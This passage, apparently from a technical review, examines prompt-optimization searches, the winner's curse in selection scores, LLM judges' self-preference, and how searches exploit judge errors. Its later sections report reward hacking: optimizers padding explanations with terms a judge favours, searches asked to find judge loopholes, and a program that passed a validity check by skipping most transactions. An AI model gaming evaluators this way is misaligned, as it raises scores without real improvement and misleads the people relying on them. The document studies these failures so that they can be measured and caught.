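| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This drop was statistically significant in three of the four cases and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. The larger set also produced a clearly better instruction on TREC, but on GSM8K the difference was within the noise. On Banking77, the 16-item searches showed an apparent gain of 12.5 points, but the instructions they produced were slightly worse than the starting point.

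Real gains are easy to find when a search starts from a one-sentence instruction, so Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a competent starting instruction. Over eight runs with 16 items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Scores therefore need the most checking when a search has already found the easy improvements.

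### GEPA and MIPROv2

They also examined two widely used programs for improving prompts. GEPA rewrites a prompt using records of its failures, keeps a growing pool of candidates, and returns the one that scores best on a validation set, which is its selection set. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed list of instructions, then searches among them. The table compares the gains on the validation set and on the 600 held-out items, averaged over five runs.

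| Program and task | Items | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 items as with 256, even though its reported gains were far too high. The GEPA runs had a fixed budget of 1,000 evaluations, and a small set uses fewer per candidate, so the 16-item runs could make about ten times as many rewrites. This probably made up for choosing among them less reliably. MIPROv2 had practically the same instructions to choose from in both conditions, so the small set had no such advantage, and on TREC the larger set doubled the real gain. More search did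 not eliminate the overstatement. With 16 items and 2,250 evaluations, GEPA's reported gain on TREC exceeded the real one by 26.5 points.

The formula tracked how the overstatement changed with the number of items and the length of the search, but its predictions were too low for GEPA. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted value. GEPA had already used the validation set to build its pool, which the formula does not account for.

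All these tasks had answer keys, but Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found a similar shortfall when language models helped set the score. Their agent writes research reports with citations, and judges assess whether each cited page is relevant and supports the claim. GEPA raised the average reward from 0.672 to 0.874 on the 24 validation tasks, a gain of 0.20. On 500 held-out tasks about other topics, the optimized prompts raised it from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of only 0.08.

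Lumer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to choosing among candidates with few tasks and a noisy judge, rather than to memorization. Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were facts copied from the training questions, but when the team tested the prompt on those questions, the copied facts earned no extra reward.

Other searches show the same pattern to a lesser degree. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items. Wang, Zhu and colleagues evolved harnesses, the software and prompts around an agent's model, and found that the improvements carried over poorly to held-out tasks (*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, 2026).

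Even without held-out items, a developer can get a rough warning by estimating how large a gain luck alone would produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) made this comparison for GEPA. In one run with nine candidates and 100 items, luck alone would typically have given the best of nine equally good candidates a gain of 2.6 points. The reported gain was 1.3 points, and accuracy on the test items fell by 0.8 points. In another run, the reported gain of 6.0 points was above the 95th percentile of gains expected from luck alone, and the winner gained 4.4 points on the test items.

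### What happens when a search reuses its items

The formula assumes that each generation is scored on fresh items. But nearly every search scores all its candidates on the same selection set, because labelled items cost money. Once a lucky candidate becomes the incumbent, it keeps its inflated score, and the next candidate has to beat that score on the same items. The search then tends to replace one lucky incumbent with a luckier one. In the pre-registered runs with 16 items, the incumbent's score was 7.6 points too high on average in the first three generations, relative to any error in the starting score, and 13.6 points too high after the tenth. With 256 items, the later figure was 1.7 points.

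An inflated incumbent score also helps the search reject bad changes, because a new candidate that does not share the incumbent's luck has to be considerably better to win. The search may reject some good changes too. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in. Their data are consistent with it but do not establish how large it is.

Drawing new items for every generation removes the accumulated luck, but it doesn't necessarily improve the search. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, with 64 items and three runs, the search made 33 changes instead of 16 and gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. When most proposals are harmful, each fresh draw gives a harmful one another chance to win by luck. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, especially since the proposer in this early experiment also took its examples of mistakes from the selection set.

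Reusing selection items is also riskier when the proposer sees its mistakes on them, because it can then write instructions that suit only those items. Hu and Tang avoided this in the main study by taking the proposer's examples from a separate pool of 256 items. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, also keep one set hidden from the proposer, which learns only whether the search accepted each change. They prove that the hidden set's scores then stay reliable for a limited number of acceptances. Twenty decisions with at most three acceptances can turn out in only 1,351 ways, so the proposer has far fewer opportunities to adapt to the hidden items than if it also saw the scores.

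### Stricter rules for accepting a change

One remedy is to require better evidence before the search replaces its incumbent. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same items, and items that both get right or both get wrong are ignored. Each remaining item is a bet of half the current stake on the candidate, so the stake, which starts at 1, grows by half if only the candidate is right and halves if only the incumbent is right. The search accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20.

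Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and a theorem about fair games says the chance of the running total ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the search checks the total, so the search can stop early on a clear winner. With an ordinary significance test, the number of items has to be fixed beforehand.

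In ZayxShawn's main experiments, small Qwen models revised their own prompts for mathematics problems, using a selection set of 40 items. One experiment started with a harmful instruction that the search could remove. Greedy selection removed it but also made other changes, and 30% to 42% of all its changes brought no improvement on a separate set of 120 items. PACE made only the one useful change and used about 18% fewer evaluations. In a second experiment, no large improvement was available. Greedy selection made 13 to 21 changes per run, at least 72% of them useless or harmful, and the smallest model's score fell by 4.9 points. PACE averaged fewer than one change per run.

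These experiments favor a cautious rule, because they offered either one large improvement or none worth having. When ZayxShawn reduced the available improvement to 18 points, PACE captured 14 and greedy selection captured all 18. The guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time, so testing 100 worthless candidates can still produce up to five false acceptances on average. Hu and Tang point out that it no longer holds if the search first picks the best of several candidates or reuses items across generations, and most searches do both.

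Their own results for whole searches are discouraging. They compared greedy selection with three stricter rules in the pre-registered study.

- A significance test accepted the best candidate only if it beat the incumbent at the usual 5% level. With 16 items, it ended 7.4 points below greedy selection on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one.
- Select-then-confirm chose a winner on half the selection set and required it to beat the incumbent on the other half too. With 16 items, it ended 1.6 points below greedy selection on average.
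- A calibrated rule used earlier trial runs to estimate how often a rewrite helps and how much candidates differ, and accepted a candidate only if its expected improvement was positive. It ended 2.1 points below greedy selection.

The last two differences could be chance, but neither rule showed an advantage. The calibrated rule had beaten greedy selection by 0.77 points per decision on single decisions with 16 fresh items. Hu and Tang tried the published PACE rule only on single decisions. It avoided greedy selection's average loss of 0.47 points, but with 16 items it gained almost nothing, because a candidate rarely gets eight more wins than losses on so few items.

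Caution probably does more harm over a whole search, because a missed improvement is missing from every later candidate and because lock-in already makes greedy selection more cautious than it looks. Stricter rules still make sense when a bad change would do serious harm, for example when every accepted prompt goes straight into use. Another risk in that situation is losing one category of task while the average score rises, which Hamm and Zhang report happened at some point in 13 of 30 runs that accepted changes on the average alone. It happened in none of 30 runs where every accepted change also had to keep each category near its starting level or its best level so far.

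### How to report the gain

A developer can correct the reported gain without changing the search. The simplest way is to score the starting and final candidates on items the search never used. Hu and Tang tested this audit on 151 runs with 16 selection items, in which the average real gain was 6.2 points. The table compares several estimates of that gain. Bias is the average error, and typical error is the root-mean-square error, which also counts errors that cancel out in the average.

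| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-loop scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| In-loop scores, shrunk by *h*² | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 new items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 new items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 new items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinking each winner's lead by *h*² requires no extra evaluations and removes almost all the average bias, but it shrank the leads too much in the searches on TREC, where the gains were real, and too little in the others. An audit on 64 items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search used. It is right on average, but a single audit is typically off by about 6 points, as much as the average gain it is supposed to measure. Hu and Tang estimate that confirming a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items. The audit items also have to stay out of the search. If the developer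 audits ten finished candidates and publishes the best, the audit items have been used for selection, and the winner's curse again biases the published score upward.

SIREN, a method from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is for cases where a developer still has to choose among several finalists. It freezes the shortlist when the search ends, then randomly splits a separate pool of items in half. It uses one half to weight the finalists and the other to score them, and averages the results over ten splits. It then calculates a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the choice and the scores, whereas an ordinary interval is calculated as if the developer had picked the winner in advance.

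In tests with eleven models on mathematics and law questions, the ordinary report, which gives the winner's score on the whole pool, was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value. Most of that difference seems to come from SIREN's weighting rather than luck. A finalist whose accuracy is five points higher gets only about 5% more weight, so SIREN's result is close to the average of the shortlist. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the ordinary report was off by 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24. The experiment therefore gives little reason to distrust a winner that a developer picked from a short list using a large separate pool. SIREN also treats the shortlist as fixed, so it does not measure how another run of the search would turn out.

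### Errors that fresh items repeat

Hu and Tang scored their candidates by fixed rules, so a correct answer counted as correct on every item. Luck could inflate a candidate's score only through the choice of items, and testing on new items removed that inflation. A judge can also make the same mistake on every item. If the shop's judge favors descriptions that open with a question, a prompt that always produces such openings will gain on both the 16 products in the selection set and 600 held-out ones. The held-out score will then agree with the in-loop score, though both are too high.

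Suppose the four candidates again have a true spread of 2 points, and the judge's fixed likes and dislikes add an unrelated spread of 3 points. Even with an unlimited number of items, the formula gives an expected winning score 3.7 points above the average, of which only 1.1 points are real. The other 2.6 points would appear on held-out items too. A developer who calculated *h*² from the judge's scores would count the spread from its likes and dislikes as real differences and conclude that the scores were perfectly reliable.

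Exact evaluators can have this kind of fault too. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that decide the order in which a database processes its transactions. Each evaluation used one random workload, so the researchers re-evaluated the best programs on new workloads to reduce the effect of chance. One program still scored more than four times any earlier result. It scheduled only one in every hundred transactions, and the validity check, which was the same for every workload, did not test whether any were missing.

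The held-out gain that Lumer and colleagues measured has this limitation too. Testing on 500 new tasks removed the effect of luck on the 24 validation tasks, but the same judges scored both sets, so any bias toward a certain citation style would have affected both scores. The gain persisted when the researchers also tried a judge from a different model family.

A search for a single text, such as the original bottle description, has no items to hold out. Scoring E again with the same judge corrects only for a score that was high by chance. If the judge consistently scores E too high, that bias also made the search more likely to pick E, and only a different evaluator can detect it.

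## When a judge favours its own model's writing

Suppose the shop also pays a copywriter for a bottle description, and shoppers find it exactly as good as candidate E. The judge runs on the model that wrote E, and it gives E an 8 and the copywriter's text a 7. If the judge does the same over many such pairs, it has a self-preference of one point.

In terms of the judge's error on a candidate, *e*(*c*),

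self-preference = (average *e* for texts by the judge's own model) − (average *e* for comparable texts from elsewhere).

Comparable texts match in true quality and in general features such as length. Without that condition, other explanations are easy to mistake for self-preference.

A judge may favour its own model's writing because that writing is better than its rivals'. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer doctors' questions and then rank all the answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the others, but the other judges also ranked Claude Opus 5 first overall.

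The judge may also rate long or polished text higher, whoever wrote it. In the same study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. A judge whose own model writes long answers will therefore seem to favor its own writing, even though any other model that writes equally long answers gains just as much.

Self-recognition is a judge's ability to tell which text its own model wrote. It is also distinct from self-preference, since a judge can prefer its model's style without identifying the author, or identify the author and give no extra credit.

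### Recognizing its own text

Early research treated a model's recognition of its own writing as the likely cause of the bias. For *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. They then gave each model its own summary alongside one by another model or a person, and asked it in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

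All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. The experiment included no human ratings of quality, but the models' preferences were inconsistent with each other. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own 30% of the time if the two agree. In the experiment, the two figures added up to more than 100%.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, reaching over 90% accuracy with 500 examples. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, and models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fit the same pattern. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. A test with false labels gave some support for a causal link. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever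 summary was labelled with their own name, but on the other the labels made no clear difference.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that such labels can bias a judge's verdict in either direction. Removing them is easy, but the judge can still recognise its own writing by its style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the style as well. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged its own answer against a rival's. The researchers looked at the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right.

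Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognize it and more likely to pick the rival's correct answer. Human raters found the altered answers as good as the originals. A stronger disguise, in which the judge first paraphrased the rival's answer so that both were in its own style, made the judge more likely to recognize its own answer and to prefer it when it was wrong. With no difference in style, the judge seems to have chosen the answer it agreed with.

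Paraphrasing is also of limited use in a search. If the candidates are research hypotheses, the judge can read a reworded copy while the search keeps the original. But the wording of a bottle description is part of what the judge has to assess, so a paraphrase would change the candidate.

### Predictable text

Another explanation is that judges like text they find predictable. The usual measure is perplexity. If a text has *N* tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gives the *i*-th one probability *p_i* after reading everything before it, then

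perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p_i*).

A perplexity of 5 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Models write by choosing likely tokens, so they usually assign low perplexity to their own texts.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges favour their own model's writing, using Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had voted for the better of two answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as judge agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested.

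Wataoka and colleagues compared open models' verdicts with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Most of these judges favored the more predictable answer, and did so more strongly than people did. The effect was about as strong when another model had written both answers, which suggests that self-preference may be a side effect of favoring predictable text. The researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because OpenAI did not expose the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

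Later evidence suggests that perplexity is at most part of the cause. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges check answers against yes-or-no criteria. On a programming benchmark, each criterion was whether the code would pass a particular test, so the correct verdict was known. Even among code that they found highly predictable, judges wrongly passed their own model's failures 1.48 times as often as those of unrelated models. The ratio varied more sharply with recognition, from 1.88 for code that the judge identified as its own to 0.72 for its own code that it failed to identify.

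*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested models at successive stages of post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At each stage, the model judged pairs of stories written by models from another family. Post-training made the models' own writing more predictable but barely changed how strongly they favoured predictable writing as judges. A model's writing can therefore change without a similar change in its preferences as a judge.

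### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Tasks with known answers let researchers separate a justified preference from a harmful one. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They focused on pairs with exactly one correct answer, where a judge's preference for its own answer is justified if that answer is correct and harmful if it is not.

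Most of the preference was justified. On the mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer from such a pair, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 960 of 1,000 pairs, and the model chooses its own answer in all 960. If it also chooses its own answer in 34 of the 40 pairs where that answer is wrong, it is right about 97% of the times it chooses its own answer, although it misses 85% of its own mistakes.

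Those misses may have little to do with who wrote the answer, because a model that can't solve a problem often can't tell a wrong solution from a right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which the judge's own answer and another model's answer were both worse than a reference answer, and measured how likely the judge was to choose each inferior answer over the reference. They defined self-preference as the difference between these two probabilities.

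On average, only 10.4% of the measured bias remained across 37,448 comparisons from repeats of four earlier studies. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The table shows some of these results.

| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
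| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B, general knowledge | 43.2% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Weak and strong judges differed. Many small models had no self-preference left, but Qwen2.5 72B kept 31% to 40% of its original figure on all three tasks that Chen and colleagues had used. Developers usually want the strongest judge they can afford, so the 10.4% average is probably too optimistic for them. However, the mathematics figure for Qwen2.5 72B comes from only 20 questions.

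In the last row, GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than its own, which is evidence against the study that started this line of research. The control is imperfect here because it only requires both summaries to lose to the reference. The other models were newer than GPT-4, so their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

The 90% that is not self-preference still matters for a search, because when the same model proposes and judges, the judge is least reliable on the problems where the proposer makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that judging accuracy rose with accuracy on the task, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. A judge that is better at the task may therefore help more than one that merely cannot identify the author.

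Chen and colleagues also found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned before the verdict, and least often if they were models trained to reason at length. After Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, notably for the Qwen judges. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two commercial models as they judged whether answers followed instructions that code can check, such as a ban on commas. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at high effort, but the ratio of false passes for its own answers to false passes for unrelated models' answers also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. Neither figure changed much for GPT-5. Reasoning can therefore help a judge find mistakes, including its own, without making it as strict with its own answers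 as with other models'.

### Newer judges and their relatives

Precise criteria do not remove this bias either. In a programming test by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was right on 97% of all the tests, so the ratio compares small numbers of mistakes. Its own bugs may also be harder to spot. When the researchers grouped the programs by how often the judges as a whole misjudged them, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, but zero in the easiest.

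The bias varies a lot between models. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points out of 100 relative to a panel's verdict, while the two Llama judges were harder on their own answers than on other models' answers. Pombal and colleagues also found a considerably stronger bias when judges compared two answers than when they scored each one separately. Pairwise comparison is therefore risky if only one of the two candidates comes from the judge's own model.

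Ansari and colleagues tested newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions submitted by practicing doctors, then ranked all eight models' answers without being told which model had written which. To cancel out differences in quality, the researchers measured bias as the average rank an answer received from the other seven judges minus the rank its own model gave it. If the others place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, the bias is two positions.

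The average bias was 1.22 positions, ranging from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the Qwen judges, whose answers usually came near the bottom, ranked those answers higher than the other judges did. Judges also placed their own answers above about 65% of rival answers on average. If all eight had agreed on the order, that average would have been 50%, because each win for one model is a loss for another.

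Neither the names nor the rubric explains this bias. Showing the names on a sample of 200 questions reduced it slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. When the judges ranked answers to 100 questions without a rubric, it was 1.26. However, the bias is measured only against the rankings of other language models. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their review by physicians, so a judge that ranked its own answer higher than the others did may sometimes have been right.

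The obvious remedy is to use a different model as the judge, but one from the proposer's own family is a poor choice. In the programming test, GPT-5 wrongly passed the failures of a smaller OpenAI model 12 times as often as those of unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own failures 1.8 times as often as those of unrelated models, and those of Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, 1.6 times as often. Ansari and colleagues also found that judges favored the two answers from their own family by an average of 1.27 positions, though that average includes each judge's own answer. A judge from an unrelated family avoids this favoritism, though different families still share some errors.

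### When a bonus changes the winner

What self-preference does to a search depends on who wrote the candidates. The argument here is a thought experiment with invented numbers.

If one model wrote every candidate and the judge adds the same bonus to each, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the bonus depends on how typical each text is of that model's writing.

| Candidate | True quality | Equal bonus | Score | Bonus for typical text | Score |
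|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 8.0 | 0.5 | **8.5** | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Typical | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.9 | **8.4** |

The unusual text is 0.5 points better, but the typical text wins because its bonus is 0.8 points larger. With equal bonuses, the unusual text would win. The same arithmetic applies if the unusual text comes from a copywriter or another company's model. GPT-5's 4 points out of 100 would be 0.4 points on this scale, enough to change the winner only when the candidates are close, as they usually are late in a search.

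When a search starts from human writing, the proposer's first rewrite of the copywriter's description gains the bonus simply by being in the model's style. The score rises even if the text is no better, and the search discards the original. Every later candidate also carries some bonus, so the scores don't show that the bonus helped the first rewrite win.

A bonus for typical text can have a small effect in one generation and a large effect over many. Suppose a judge chooses among four candidates whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the bonus has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and is unrelated to quality. By the formula for the winner's curse, the winner is about 0.44 points better than the average candidate. Without the bonus, it would be about 0.52 points better, so each choice loses less than a tenth of a point. But unlike random errors, which favour a different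 kind of text each time, the bonus always favours typical text. If offspring inherit their parents' style, the candidates become more typical with every generation.

### Whether searches converge on one style

Some evidence suggests that judges reward typical text. Jiang and colleagues studied 26,000 open-ended requests and found that models repeat themselves and each other, and that judges prefer the most common outputs (cited in *The One-Word Census*, 2026). A judge from another family might therefore favour the same typical candidates as the proposer's own model would.

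A search can also lose variety without any judge. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that steer an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. The main experiment covered 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, with 300 rewrites in each chain.

To separate structure from detail, the researchers replaced specific actions and directions with placeholders, so that two programs counted as the same if they differed only in whether the agent turned left or right. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the rewrites returned to a structure that had already appeared. Many chains ended up alternating between a few versions. The traditional method, which replaces a random part of the program, did not converge in a comparable way. The effect appeared with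 several models and all the wordings, though its speed varied.

If the bottle descriptions all sound alike after thirty generations, the judge may have contributed little to the similarity. A direct test would run the same proposer twice, once with the judge choosing the parents and once with random choices, and measure how quickly the candidates become similar in each run. None of these studies did this. The typicality bonus could plausibly lead a judge to narrow a search, but the size of its effect in a real search is unknown.

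A developer can guard against both causes by making unusual candidates compete mainly with each other. The early story-writing search did this by keeping the best text of each type, so a conventional romance could not displace an odd horror story even if the judge much preferred the romance. The judge can still favour the more typical text within a type.

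## How search exploits a judge's errors

Suppose the steel bottle keeps tea hot for twelve hours, and the shop's judge gives higher scores to descriptions with bigger numbers. A description with the correct figure of twelve hours scores 7. One rewrite happens to change the figure to eighteen hours and scores 8, so it becomes a parent. A few generations later, a description with a figure of three days scores 9. This can happen without the proposer planning to deceive anyone, because the search keeps whatever scores higher and exaggerating the number is the easiest way to raise the score. Raising the score without improving the description is called exploitation.

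Four premises together lead to this result.

1. The judge errs in a consistent direction, so some recognizable kind of candidate always gets more than it deserves.
2. The proposer's variations can reach candidates of that kind.
3. Reaching them is easier than making a real improvement that raises the score as much.
4. Selection sees only the score.

If all four conditions hold, most variations that raise the score do so through the judge's errors, and the search moves toward those errors. Suppose one rewrite in 20 makes a description one point better, and one in five adds an exaggeration that the judge rewards with one point. Four out of five score gains then come from exaggeration. The exaggerations accumulate over generations because offspring inherit them.

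True quality can hold steady or rise even when search exploits a judge's errors. For example, a description can become more vivid but less honest, and it gets worse overall only if the harm from exaggeration outweighs the benefit of the other changes. Each premise also needs evidence, because any of them can be false.

### Errors that point the same way

A search can exploit a judge's error only if the error is tied to a feature that candidates can inherit, such as length or typical phrasing. Judges have been seen to reward both. A search can't build on random errors, because offspring don't inherit a lucky score, or on a bonus that every candidate receives equally, because it gives none of them an advantage.

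Tidy appearance may be another such feature. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is a field report on failures during several months of automated prompt optimization at work, mostly for reviewing contracts. Its single author noted the failures while pursuing other goals, so the report can't show how common they are. The ten test suites had between 9 and 100 cases each, all the models came from one family, and the pass rates come from single runs.

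In one suite, a judge rated software from 1 to 5. It gave a 4 for robustness to a program that kept reserving memory and never released it, so the program would crash under steady use. The judge praised the program's conventional style, but a human expert gave it a 1. The judge also gave a 4 to a component that never closed its connections, which the expert rated 2. It gave another 4 to a program that contained passwords in plain text and silently discarded every error, and described the error handling as defensive. Wahi calls such leniency "a consistent direction of error". Three selected examples are weak evidence for that, but in all three the code looked neat and the flaw was in how it would behave when run.

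The report also describes errors in which judges were too harsh. One judge failed an agent for not flagging a stray semicolon, even though the agent had flagged a forbidden three-year contract term. A search can exploit harsh errors too, since a candidate scores higher by avoiding whatever the judge wrongly punishes.

Wahi tried to repair the software judge over six rounds, comparing its ratings with reference ratings for 54 code directories.

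| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limit for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limit for code with unclosed connections | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons first, score last | 51.9% | 0.57 |

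Wahi concludes that rewording a rubric achieves little and that having the judge reason before it scores works. The sample of 54 directories is too small to support much of that. Each directory is worth 1.9 percentage points, so the first five rounds differ by at most two directories, and the last round gained three over the starting rubric. People had rated only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to match those people had rated the other 39. Landesberg's judge became less accurate when it reasoned before scoring, so the benefit of that order may not be general. Still, four sensible attempts to make the judge stricter left it about as inaccurate as before.

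Tuning a judge on a few examples can also make it look better than it is. One prompt matched the reference ratings for 80% of the 15 directories used to tune it, but for only 51.9% of all the directories.

### Whether variation can reach the errors

A judge's errors are harmless if the search never produces the candidates the judge overrates. An experiment that predates language-model judges shows how much this depends on how the search varies its candidates. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures using image classifiers, neural networks that name the object in a photograph. A picture's fitness was the classifier's confidence that it showed a given object, such as a starfish. The researchers had hoped to get recognizable pictures.

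With a classifier for handwritten digits, every run took fewer than 50 generations to find images that the network labeled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. To people, some of these images looked like television static and others like abstract patterns. The researchers then used a larger network, trained on 1.3 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of objects, and compared two ways of varying the images.

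| How the search varied its images | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Changing individual pixels | 20,000 | 21.6% |
| Changing a small program that draws regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.1% |

The classifier had the same errors in both searches. Changing pixels produced images that it labeled with at least 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 kinds of object. The pattern-drawing programs found far more of the errors because they could repeat a distinctive detail across the whole picture. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background but did not show a ball. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated details by hand, the classifier's confidence often dropped slightly, so the repetition had raised the score.

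On a website where people chose which images to breed from, the same kind of program had produced pictures that both people and the classifier could recognize. When the classifier chose instead, the search usually found pictures that people couldn't recognize but that scored just as well.

Nguyen and colleagues retrained the classifiers with the misleading images as a separate class, then evolved new ones. The digit classifier was as easy to fool after 15 rounds as before, but a single round cut the photograph classifier's median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. This was apparently because the network had learned to recognize pictures drawn by that kind of program. It might therefore still be fooled by images evolved with another kind of variation.

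A language model writes fluent text, so it is unlikely to produce gibberish. It may also avoid tricks that it recognizes as tricks. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran GEPA on three tasks they chose because each had a known loophole. The proposers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus.

In one task, a smaller model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases, then list every reason why a link might be invalid. A language model read the whole answer and judged the links. Honest objections could lead it to reject a link, so a prompt could raise the score by discouraging them. The proposers seemed reluctant to suggest such tricks, and in the main runs the researchers explicitly asked for them. Scores then generally rose on all three tasks while true quality fell. The search could reach the loopholes, but when nobody asks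 for tricks, a proposer's reluctance probably gives some protection.

That protection is unreliable if the trick looks like good advice. In Wahi's contract reviews, an agent had to explain each problem it found, and a judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge heavily weighted certain standard terms. The optimizer wasn't asked to look for loopholes, but it changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding problems did not change.

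### When exploitation is the easier route

Adding vocabulary took one edit to a prompt. Finding contract problems more precisely would have required better legal reasoning, which a new prompt may not be able to supply. Exploits often take this little effort. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, for example, single sentences exploited quirks in the scoring code.

Part of the jump from 23.1% to 80.0% may have corrected an earlier error, though. The same kind of judge had failed some correct explanations because they lacked a standard phrase, so the original score may have been too low. Even so, the higher score gave no evidence that the agent had improved. The suites that tested explanations had only 9 to 19 cases each, so the exact percentages mean little.

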